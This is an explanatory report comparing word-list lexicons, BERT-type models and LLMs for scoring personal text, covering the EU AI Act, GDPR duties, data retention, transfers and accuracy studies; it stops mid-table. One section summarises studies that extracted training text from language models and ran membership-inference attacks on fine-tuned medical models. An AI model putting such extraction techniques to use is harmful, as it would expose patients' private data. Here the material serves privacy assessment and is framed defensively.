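The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) help interpret this phrase. They are not binding, and the Commission warns that no list can be used to decide automatically which systems meet the definition.

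BERT-type models and LLMs clearly count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, because they learned from data. The Commission excludes systems that follow fixed, human-written rules and involve no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage, which almost certainly rules out a plain word counter. One of its examples of an excluded system is a database search for every customer who bought a certain product last month, and searching a message for listed words is not very different.

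VADER is probably outside the definition too. Some of its numbers come from averages of people's ratings, but its rules were written by its developers, not learned by the program. The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that judges positions by predefined rules. VADER's rules for "but" and exclamation marks are comparable.

The Commission also includes systems that apply experts' encoded knowledge, but that passage is about systems that reason from such knowledge, for example to diagnose a patient from symptoms. A word counter doesn't reason in this way. Someone could still argue that the passage covers a word list written by psychologists, because it mentions "searching" and "matching" among the systems' operations and, taken literally, would include such a list.

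A lexicon is more likely to count as AI if it is combined with a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. A parser could correct VADER's mistake with "The food here isn't really all that great" by linking "isn't" to "great". The Commission's examples of AI include classical language processing that uses grammar and logic to extract a text's meaning, even if people wrote all the rules. A developer who made a lexicon more accurate by adding a parser could therefore bring it under the Act. The guidelines give no clear boundary between VADER's rule of checking three words back and a simple parser.

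Lexicons whose weights come from logistic regression, like the Sahar crisis chat classifier, are the least certain case. They resemble the Commission's example of an AI spam filter, which learns from emails that people have labelled. However, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It says these systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that many years of use can be a sign of this.

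The exclusion may cover logistic regression itself, which is long established. But the Commission's examples include weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, so the exclusion may cover only software that makes such calculations faster. Another passage excludes predictions that a basic statistical rule can match, but its examples are as simple as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A classifier that weighs 38 categories to decide whether someone is in immediate danger does considerably more than that.

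An organisation that uses trained weights for serious decisions would be safer to assume that the Act applies. It can't avoid the Act just by freezing the weights, because the definition covers how developers built the system as well as how it runs. The Act could also cover a word list that an LLM drew up, since its introduction excludes only rules "defined solely by natural persons".

### High-risk uses and the new dates

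The Commission notes that most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for the uses listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education and access to essential services among these uses.

According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat, for example, a tool that scores and shortlists job candidates as high-risk. They do not treat as high-risk a tool that flags potentially discriminatory words in job advertisements, or one that tracks an employer's reputation through anonymised online sentiment. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a system can be high-risk even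 when a person makes the final decision, if it heavily influences which candidates advance.

The employer's LLM for scoring teamwork would therefore be high-risk. Its word counter might reject more good applicants than the LLM, but it probably would not be high-risk because it would not count as AI.

Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates for a text classifier are now:

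| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original list of banned practices |
| August 2, 2026 | Most provisions that have no separate date |
| December 2, 2027 | Classification rules and main duties for Annex III uses such as recruitment, originally due on August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | The same rules for AI in certain regulated products |
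| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply to its category, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that bought a scoring tool in 2026 might therefore avoid the duties as long as the vendor made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline even if their design has not changed.

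### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

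Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part, as Agent Liability EU points out in *EU AI Act Article 86*. If a recruiter rejects someone after considering an LLM's score along with other evidence, the applicant might have a right to an explanation under Article 86 but not under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. If the score came from a word counter, the applicant would probably have no right to an explanation under either article.

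It is unclear when this right begins. Regulation 2026/1744 did not change Article 86 or the date it applies. The law firm A&O Shearman writes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from August 2, 2026, which would include Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2, 2027.

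An applicant rejected with the help of an LLM in autumn 2026 could argue that Article 86 already applies, because Annex III lists recruitment and lawmakers would have postponed the article if they had wanted to. The employer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies. The employer's argument seems stronger because of the special treatment for older systems, which exempts "operators", including organisations that use a system, from the whole Act and not just the postponed duties. A literal reading would exempt the employer from Article 86 even after December 2027 if the system was already on the market and its design stayed the same.

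An employer that wants to avoid this argument could explain its decisions now. A letter like the second LLM reply, with a few sentences on what the recruiter considered, would cover most of what Article 86 requires.

### Scoring emotions in written text

The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, so scoring the text of staff messages for anger should fall outside it. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists inferring emotions from written text among the examples outside the ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the same interpretation.

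As an example of a banned system, CMS describes a call centre's use of webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger. A program that scored only written transcripts of the same calls would apparently be outside the ban, whether it used a lexicon or an LLM. The employees might reasonably find the two systems equally intrusive.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat keystroke analysis, which measures how someone types rather than what they type, as a possible basis for sorting people by biometric data. They do not treat social media activity that way. If the same approach applies to emotions, a company that adds typing speed to its AI-based anger score could bring the program under the ban.

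Renaming the score would not help much. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, companies should not get around the rules by describing an "angry emotion" as an "angry attitude", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is less clear whether detecting someone's mood counts as detecting an emotion.

The anger program can fall outside the ban and still be unlawful. It may be high-risk if it uses AI to evaluate workers, and the GDPR applies to the messages whatever kind of program processes them.

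### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty to explain. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can read these factors directly from a weighted word count, whereas with a neural network it may have to choose between attribution methods that give different answers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. Because the duty comes from the regulation, it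 would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

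## Where personal text goes and what data protection law requires

An organisation owes someone an explanation only if it uses a score in certain ways, but most of its other GDPR duties begin as soon as its program reads the person's text. Several of these duties depend on who receives a copy of the text.

A psychiatric clinic in France might want to find patients who need an urgent call. One of its notes reads: "Sleeping badly since the divorce. Feels hopeless. Stopped taking sertraline two weeks ago." The note is already in the clinic's records system, so the question is which new copies a classifier would create.

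### One patient note in four set-ups

In the simplest set-up, a clinician exports the note to a laptop and runs a lexicon-based classifier, which matches the word "hopeless". The program processes the text in a fraction of a second without contacting another computer, but the exported file stays on the laptop until someone deletes it. If the laptop backs up its folders to a cloud service, the provider gets a copy too. A thief could read everything on an unencrypted laptop, so a neural network on a well-protected server might be safer for the patient.

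A fine-tuned BERT-type model on the clinic's own server handles a new note in much the same way. Training adds risk because the clinic has to gather hundreds or thousands of old notes, have people label them and decide when to delete this second collection. An outside IT firm that maintains the server and can open its files also has access to patient data.

The clinic can often use an open-weight LLM without the training collection. It downloads the model once, and the developer never receives the notes. The clinic still has to check the surrounding software. Some programs log every prompt and would therefore store whole notes, and an LLM with a web search tool could send parts of a note to a search company.

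With a hosted LLM, the clinic's software encrypts the note and sends it to the provider, whose servers decrypt it for the model to process. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the company's retention terms as of October 2025. OpenAI removes text sent through its API, the connection businesses use, from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the text. OpenAI logs nothing for customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement. Some API features also store content for later use, and how long they keep it depends on the feature and the customer's settings, so a clinic needs to check the retention terms for each feature it uses as well as those for the logs.

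Different terms apply when a clinician pastes the note into a personal ChatGPT account. The chat stays in the account until the clinician deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The clinician's settings, not the clinic's, determine whether OpenAI may use the chat to improve its models.

| Set-up | Who holds the note | For how long | Contract for handling the note | Where |
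|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon on a laptop | The clinic | Until it deletes the exported file | None | The laptop and any backup |
| BERT-type model on own server | The clinic | As it decides, including for training notes | None, unless an outside firm has access | The clinic |
| Open-weight LLM on own server | The clinic | As it decides, including for prompt logs | None, unless an outside firm has access | The clinic |
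| Hosted LLM | The clinic and the provider | 30 days in OpenAI's API logs, or not at all with zero retention | Processor contract | The provider's data centres, possibly abroad |

### Duties that apply to all four

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers health care provided by people bound by professional secrecy. It would normally let the clinic score notes to decide whom to call, but not train a product for sale. It is less clear whether the clinic could train a classifier for its own patients, partly because national rules on reusing health records differ. The lexicon and the prompted LLM avoid this question because they don't need old notes for training.

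Under the principle of data minimisation, the clinic may use only the data it needs. It could remove the patient's name, address and insurance number before any of the four programs reads the note. If the clinic replaces the name with a code and keeps the key, the note is pseudonymised but remains personal data for the clinic. Removing names may also do little to hide a person's identity if the text describes, for example, the divorce of a small town's mayor.

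An auditor needs the exact text that the program scored, which seems to conflict with minimisation. The clinic can avoid keeping a second copy by logging the note's record number, a hash of its text and the classifier's version. This works only if the records system keeps earlier versions of edited notes. A lexicon's trace also needs protection, because a log entry with the word "hopeless" beside a patient's number reveals something about that patient's health.

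Article 35 requires organisations to write an impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people and how the organisation will reduce them, before any processing that is likely to be high-risk. This includes large-scale use of health data, though a single doctor's records don't normally count as large-scale. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017, two of nine warning signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The signs include scoring people, using sensitive data and dealing with vulnerable people such as patients. A lexicon that scores psychiatric notes has all three, even though its technology is decades old.

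### Contracts with outside companies

A company that handles personal data on the clinic's behalf is a processor, and Article 28 requires a contract with it. The processor must follow the clinic's documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, get permission before using subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The clinic should also check whether the provider may use the notes for its own purposes, such as training models. OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

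The contract is necessary because another company handles the text, so the type of classifier makes no difference. A clinic needs one whether it uses a lexicon on a vendor's website or runs an open-weight LLM on a rented cloud server.

American clinics covered by the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) have a similar duty. They must sign a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles identifiable patient information for them. The agreement limits how the company may use the information and requires it to report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. Under 2016 US government guidance, this applies even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. A provider may sign such an agreement for its business service but not for its consumer chatbot, so the clinic must check that the agreement covers the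 service its staff use. HIPAA covers most health care providers and insurers, but generally not an employer that scores its staff's messages.

### Sending text to the United States

The French clinic also needs a lawful way to send any note outside the EU. For transfers to the United States, the simplest is the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, which took effect in 2023. The European Commission accepts that American companies in the framework protect personal data adequately. According to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026), the framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. The clinic should check whether its provider is one of them.

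The CJEU has struck down two earlier arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the US, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. It found that American surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, is trying to have the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, annulled. The EU's General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025, and he appealed to the CJEU on October 31. The CJEU had not ruled by November 19, 2026.

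*Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. In two of them, Latombe argues that the American court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is neither sufficiently independent nor properly established by law. Another is that American intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The last concerns the president's power to secretly change the permitted purposes of bulk collection.

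The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* poses another challenge to the framework. It upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the European Commission's decision approving the framework refers to the FTC's independence. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, asked the European Commission to review the framework. Duball reports that American and European officials both expect no practical effect. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems, whose cases ended the first two arrangements, was preparing a new complaint.

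If the court annuls the framework, the clinic could turn to standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved for transfers, but these may not help much. When the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield, it allowed companies to keep using the clauses only if they checked that the other country's law did not undermine them. A ruling that American surveillance law is inadequate would make that check hard to pass.

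Many providers let customers keep their data on European servers. This reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Staff in the United States may still have remote access, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls abroad.

### A court order that stopped deletion

In May 2025 a magistrate judge overrode OpenAI's deletion policy by ordering the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced for users. A business that sent text through the API on June 1 could no longer rely on OpenAI to delete it within 30 days, even though the business had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

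OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but complied while it appealed. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with zero retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from accounts linked to a list of websites the publishers had identified, wherever those accounts were. The French clinic's notes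 would therefore have been held for up to a few months longer than expected, while an American customer's could have been stored indefinitely.

After losing an appeal in the case, OpenAI later also gave the Times access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to the company's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It first ran a process meant to remove or mask personal details, and it restricted what the newspaper could copy. In July 2026 the Times and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider under legal pressure therefore has reasons to keep more data than it promises in its policy.

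If the clinic ran a lexicon on its own server, a court could also order it to preserve the logs, but the clinic would know about the order and could contest it. The case is a strong reason for anyone using a hosted model to choose zero retention over a provider's promise to delete the data later.

### What a trained model may remember

Deleting the training notes doesn't necessarily remove their text from a model already trained on them. Training sometimes fits a model so closely to its examples that it can reproduce passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

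Large language models can reproduce text they were trained on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 outputs that they suspected GPT-2 had copied from its training text. They confirmed that 604 were copies, some with names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. Most of that text came from the public internet, but a model can also reproduce private text that an organisation uses to fine-tune it.

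Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, tested small GPT-2 models fine-tuned on medical sentences in four languages. They gave each model the opening words of training texts and counted the different passages it reproduced exactly or nearly so. With five-word openings, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 passages, the French about 1,200, the Spanish over 6,000 and the Italian over 8,000. With longer openings, the Italian model reproduced over 13,000. Mishra and colleagues attribute the differences to the languages, but the starting model also differed for each language, which could explain some of the gap. An attacker would need to know or guess how a note begins, which may be easy if a clinic's notes follow a template.

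A BERT-type classifier is much less exposed because it outputs only a label and a score. An attacker can still attempt membership inference, using the model's confidence to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. This could matter if the clinic had trained a model only on notes from suicidal patients. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the attack was correct 59% of the time on the English model and 50% on the French one, compared with 50% for guessing on either. Of the texts it classed as training data for the English model, only 54% actually were. The models had also gone through their training data 30 times, rather than the two to four usual for BERT, which tends to increase memorisation. Eric Lehman and colleagues also could not reliably link patients' names to their conditions in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), though they tried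 mainly simple attacks.

A hand-written lexicon contains no patient's text unless its developers copied some into it. The Sahar team took phrases from real chats, and a very distinctive phrase could identify one person. Lists learned from data carry more risk, since 9,000 phrases taken automatically from conversations could include the name of a school or a friend. Someone can read either kind of list and delete the entry. To reliably remove one patient's influence from a neural network, developers usually have to retrain it.

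### When a model counts as anonymous

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself as well as to the notes it processes. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that LLMs do not store personal data, because their parameters no longer hold a record of any identifiable person. The EDPB took a stricter view that December in Opinion 28/2024, concluding that authorities cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case.

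Under the EDPB's opinion, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must take into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. The EDPB expects developers to document how they limited personal data in training and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference.

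Suppose the French clinic wants to give its fine-tuned BERT-type model to another hospital. If the model isn't anonymous, this counts as sharing patient data and needs its own legal basis. The clinic should test the model before sharing it and keep the results. The near-chance figures for the French model above would be useful evidence, but an authority could ask about stronger attacks.

The opinion also affects clinics that download an LLM, because the EDPB expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it unlawfully. A small clinic can hardly investigate a training set of trillions of tokens, so in practice it would have to rely on the developer's documents and any rulings by authorities. Even if the model is anonymous, each note the clinic runs through it is still personal data.

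### Whether a lexicon is the compliant choice

Capable LLMs can now run on local hardware, which weakens the privacy argument for lexicons. Vendors and researchers sometimes recommend lexicons as the safe choice under privacy law, mainly because the text stays on the user's machine. In *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* (2024), Isabella Wiest and colleagues ran versions of Llama 2, an open-weight LLM, on local hardware to find signs of suicidality in 100 German psychiatric reports. The best version matched the human experts' judgment on 87.5% of the reports, with a recall of 83%, and no report had to go to an outside provider. The sample was small, and choosing the best of several models and prompts on the same reports may overstate the accuracy. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and later open-weight models are far more capable.

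A lexicon needs no notes for training, so it avoids doubts about how a developer obtained such data. It also runs on almost any device. An app could score a patient's diary on the patient's own phone and send the clinic only the result, although a small neural network could do this too.

Even with these advantages, a score for suicide risk or depression is health data whichever program produced it. In 2022 the CJEU ruled that information that reveals something sensitive indirectly, such as a spouse's name that implies someone's sexual orientation, gets the same protection as information that states it openly. In 2024 it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even when it was only probable that the customer would take them. A score from a crude word count is therefore unlikely to be exempt from the rules just because it is unreliable.

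An employer that runs a depression lexicon over staff emails would create health data from messages that may not mention health. The employer would need an exception under Article 9, and consent is a weak option because employees may not feel free to refuse. An LLM that sorted the same emails into invoices and complaints would not infer anything about employees' health. An anger score for one message is probably not health data, but months of mood scores for a named person could well be.

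The EU may change what counts as personal data, which could affect pseudonymised text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information should not be personal data for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the person, even if another organisation can. The CJEU had already accepted similar reasoning in some circumstances in September 2025. Under the proposal, if the French clinic sent coded notes to an LLM provider and kept the key, the provider might be outside the GDPR for those notes. The clinic would still be covered because it could identify its patients.

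The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change, arguing that a definition should set out "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP reported. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and the institutions still have to negotiate a final text. Until they do, the clinic should treat coded notes as personal data and sign a processor contract before sending them to anyone.

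## How much accuracy a lexicon gives up

A lexicon's scores are easy to explain, and the text can stay on one laptop, but neither advantage helps a patient or employee whose score is wrong. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy people lose by choosing a model they can read.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that interpretable models often give up no accuracy. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. American courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin found it about as accurate as a short list of rules that a computer had found in arrest records. The rules predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more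 than three earlier offences.

Rudin gave two reasons to expect this elsewhere. If many different models predict about equally well from the same data, at least one of them is likely to be simple. And people who understand a model can notice and correct its mistakes, so a readable model may be more accurate than a black box. However, she made her strongest claim about data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a person's age. Text doesn't come in such columns, and most comparisons on text show a loss of accuracy.

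### Why word lists lose information

A lexicon has to give "long" the same weight in every review, although the word is praise in a review of a battery and a complaint in a review of a queue. By contrast, three earlier offences mean the same thing in every defendant's record.

People can also express the same idea in many ways, and adding more phrases to a list can cause new errors. Low and colleagues' invented message about loneliness ends with "I want out", which a counsellor might take as a sign of suicidal thoughts. A suicide lexicon that included this phrase would also flag someone who wrote it about a phone contract.

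Irony causes the opposite problem, because the listed word is there but means something else. "Great, the lift is out again" contains a word of praise and perhaps nothing that a typical list would count as negative. Unusual spellings such as "s3lf harm3d" match nothing in the list. *From dictionaries to LLMs* (Klähn, Borst-Graetz and Burghardt, 2025) explains that language models cope better with such spellings because they split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces and interpret the pieces in context.

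These problems matter less when the task is to identify a text's subject. Someone who writes about an eating disorder will probably mention food or weight, ironically or not. It is much harder to tell from a word list whether the same person feels hopeful.

### Ready-made lexicons on feelings and attitudes

*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of GPT on 47,925 texts in 12 languages, which people had labelled for sentiment, emotions, offensiveness or moral values. It compared GPT directly with lexicons on emotional tone for only 213 of these texts, all English news headlines that people had rated from 1 to 7 for sentiment and four emotions. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 to 0.77, while the scores from LIWC and a second lexicon correlated at 0.22 to 0.30.

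The gap is too large to be sampling error, even though the sample is small. For sentiment, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.17 to 0.42 for the lexicon and 0.71 to 0.82 for GPT-4 Turbo. Negation probably explains little of the gap, since the lexicon scores already reversed any emotion word that came within three words after a negation. A likelier cause is that headlines are short and often describe events without naming a feeling. "Village school to close after 140 years" may sadden readers without matching any listed word. Rathje and colleagues add that researchers had validated LIWC mainly against people's behaviour and self-reports, so it could still measure something even if it matches outside raters poorly.

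*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* also found large gaps when it tested each method on three tasks: finding tweets about resilience, finding empathetic sentences in companies' calls with investors, and separating positive from negative financial news. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
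| Best lexicon tested | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| LSTM, an older neural network | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight LLM | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.94 | Over 0.9999 |

The lexicons were reasonable choices. The one for resilience came from the researchers who had collected the tweets, and the one for financial news was Loughran and McDonald's list, which was made for company reports. But scoring single words works poorly on financial news, because "rose" is good after "profits" and bad after "losses".

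The paper's recall and precision figures imply that only 12 of the 726 test sentences were empathetic. With so few, an AUC near 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test cannot show whether GPT-4o or BERT was better. The lexicon's deficit of 0.27 is harder to attribute to chance.

A classifier can also have a high AUC and still perform poorly when true cases are this rare. GPT-4o found four of the 12 empathetic sentences and wrongly flagged ten others, using the prompt that gave it an AUC of 0.94 and the threshold that best balanced its errors. An employer that used these flags to reward empathetic managers would be wrong most of the time.

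Klähn and colleagues found a similar pattern in German. They tested five sentiment lexicons, including one for finance and one for literary criticism, on 11 text collections ranging from eighteenth-century plays to hotel reviews. They concluded that lexicons could no longer compete on accuracy. The best LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged about 97% of the best published result for each collection.

A fine-tuned model, rather than a prompted LLM, is often the most accurate alternative to a lexicon. On social media posts about the railway company Deutsche Bahn, an earlier model fine-tuned for the task scored 85.1%, while the best model Klähn and colleagues tested scored 63.7%. In Rathje and colleagues' study, the best earlier model beat the best version of GPT in 11 of 14 comparisons, mostly because of fine-tuning. An organisation with enough labelled examples can therefore often get this higher accuracy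 from a BERT-type model on its own server.

### How much trained weights recover

Unlike BERT, a ready-made lexicon treats each word separately and uses weights that nobody has adjusted to the task. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) included a method that shares only the first weakness. They had various models predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews in four product categories. Each category had equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

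| Method | Exact rating correct, across the four categories |
|---|---|
| VADER | 25% to 32% |
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | 48% to 54% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on product reviews | 54% to 56% |

The logistic regression ignores word order, and each of its scores is still a sum that a person could check. It beat VADER by 19 to 25 percentage points, while BERT beat the logistic regression by only two to six. On this task, most of VADER's deficit came from its fixed weights and general-purpose rules rather than from the limits of counting words. This gives Rudin's argument some support even for text.

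The comparison was probably unfair to VADER, though. Before running the models, Atrey and colleagues removed punctuation and common words like "the" and "and". This removed the exclamation marks VADER uses, and may also have removed "not", "very" and "but", which its rules need and standard lists of common words include. The researchers also converted VADER's score into stars by stretching the range from −1 to 1 onto 1 to 5, although reviewers may not use stars so evenly. VADER's scores had correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for BERT. By that measure, VADER was clearly worse than BERT but far better than guessing.

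Atrey and colleagues also tried to score how hard each model is to interpret, so that they could plot this against accuracy. They combined ratings from 20 experts with the model's number of parameters, and the parameter count made up 40% of the score. By their count, BERT has 183.7 million parameters and the next largest model has fewer than 70,000, so this part of the score does little except separate BERT from the other models. Across 26 combinations of methods, accuracy rose only weakly as the models became harder to interpret, and some complex combinations did worse than simple ones.

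Training a lexicon's weights doesn't always make it as accurate as a language model. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* also tested LIWC with trained weights on texts about healthcare, to identify writers with high anxiety, trust, numeracy or health literacy. LIWC's AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.70, while fine-tuned BERT's were between 0.73 and 0.85. The gap was only 0.06 for anxiety but 0.18 for trust. People may express trust in a doctor mostly by describing what happened, using few of the words in LIWC's psychological categories.

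### A lexicon that beat GPT-4o

Low and colleagues report the best result for a lexicon. They collected posts from 11 Reddit forums on subjects such as anxiety, self-harm and bullying, and tested whether each method could identify the forum a post came from. Their Suicide Risk Lexicon covers 49 risk factors for suicide, and they used logistic regression to fit a weight for each. They ran a similar test on Crisis Text Line conversations, using counsellors' labels, but did not send those private conversations to GPT-4o. The figures are average AUCs.

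| Method | Labelled examples used in training | Crisis Text Line | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC with trained weights | 4,000 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon with trained weights | 100 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon with trained weights | 300 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Suicide Risk Lexicon with trained weights | 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 7B, a small open-weight LLM | None | 0.82 | Not tested |
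| GPT-4o | None | Not tested | 0.91 |

The task suited a lexicon because the labels were largely about subject matter. A post in a forum about eating disorders will usually contain words about eating, whatever its tone.

From its 4,000 training examples, the regression also learned what posts in each forum usually look like, while GPT-4o had only a definition of each subject. Someone in the depression forum might write mostly about being lonely. GPT-4o could reasonably score that post higher for loneliness than for depression, which would lower its test score. With only 300 examples, the lexicon scored 0.88 and lost its lead, so an organisation with that many labels would have done better with GPT-4o.

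The choice of lexicon affected the score less than the number of training examples did. The purpose-made lexicon scored 0.03 higher than LIWC on Reddit when both used the same 4,000 training examples, while increasing its training examples from 100 to 4,000 raised its score by 0.09.

About 3% of the LLMs' answers were not in a readable format, and the researchers replaced these with random scores, which may account for part of the lexicon's lead. If GPT-4o failed that often, the random scores would have lowered its AUC by roughly 0.01 to 0.03, about the size of the gap. In practice, an organisation would ask the model again.

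The comparison also lacks a fine-tuned BERT-type model, which could have learned from the same 4,000 examples, so it doesn't test whether a lexicon makes the best use of the data. It shows only that a well-made lexicon with plenty of training data can match an LLM that has none.

### Testing whether a classifier knows the obvious phrases

A classifier can have a high AUC and still miss something obvious. If "anorexia" is rare in the test posts, a classifier that never recognises it will lose hardly any accuracy. Low and colleagues therefore developed what they call content validity test sets. Clinicians rate how typical a phrase is of a construct, such as "I'm a burden" for the feeling of being a burden to others. The researchers then run each of the most typical phrases through the classifier on its own:

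content validity score = phrases the classifier flags ÷ phrases in the test set

Of the classifiers in the Reddit test, the Suicide Risk Lexicon with 4,000 training examples flagged 98% of these phrases on average, compared with 94% for GPT-4o and 88% for LIWC. The lexicon had a large advantage because the phrases came from it. It probably missed some only because their trained weights were too low to reach the threshold. GPT-4o's result is more impressive because it had no such help. It flagged 85% of the phrases in its worst category, while the lexicon flagged 78% in its worst.

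The score also doesn't count false alarms, so a program that flagged every text would get 100%. Gemma 2B, the smallest LLM in the study, flagged 92% of the phrases but had an AUC of only 0.61 on real conversations. A buyer could make the test fairer by taking phrases from an independent source, such as a diagnostic manual, and adding some that the classifier shouldn't flag, such as "My phone died" for a suicide classifier.

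### Unusual texts and different groups of people

An average can also hide poor results on particular kinds of text. To check for this, *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* measured how similar each text was to the average text in its collection and divided the collection into quarters, from the most unusual texts to the most typical. It calculated an AUC for each quarter and reported the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the four AUCs divided by their mean. A lower coefficient means more even performance across the quarters.

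| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Financial news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most even lexicon tested | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
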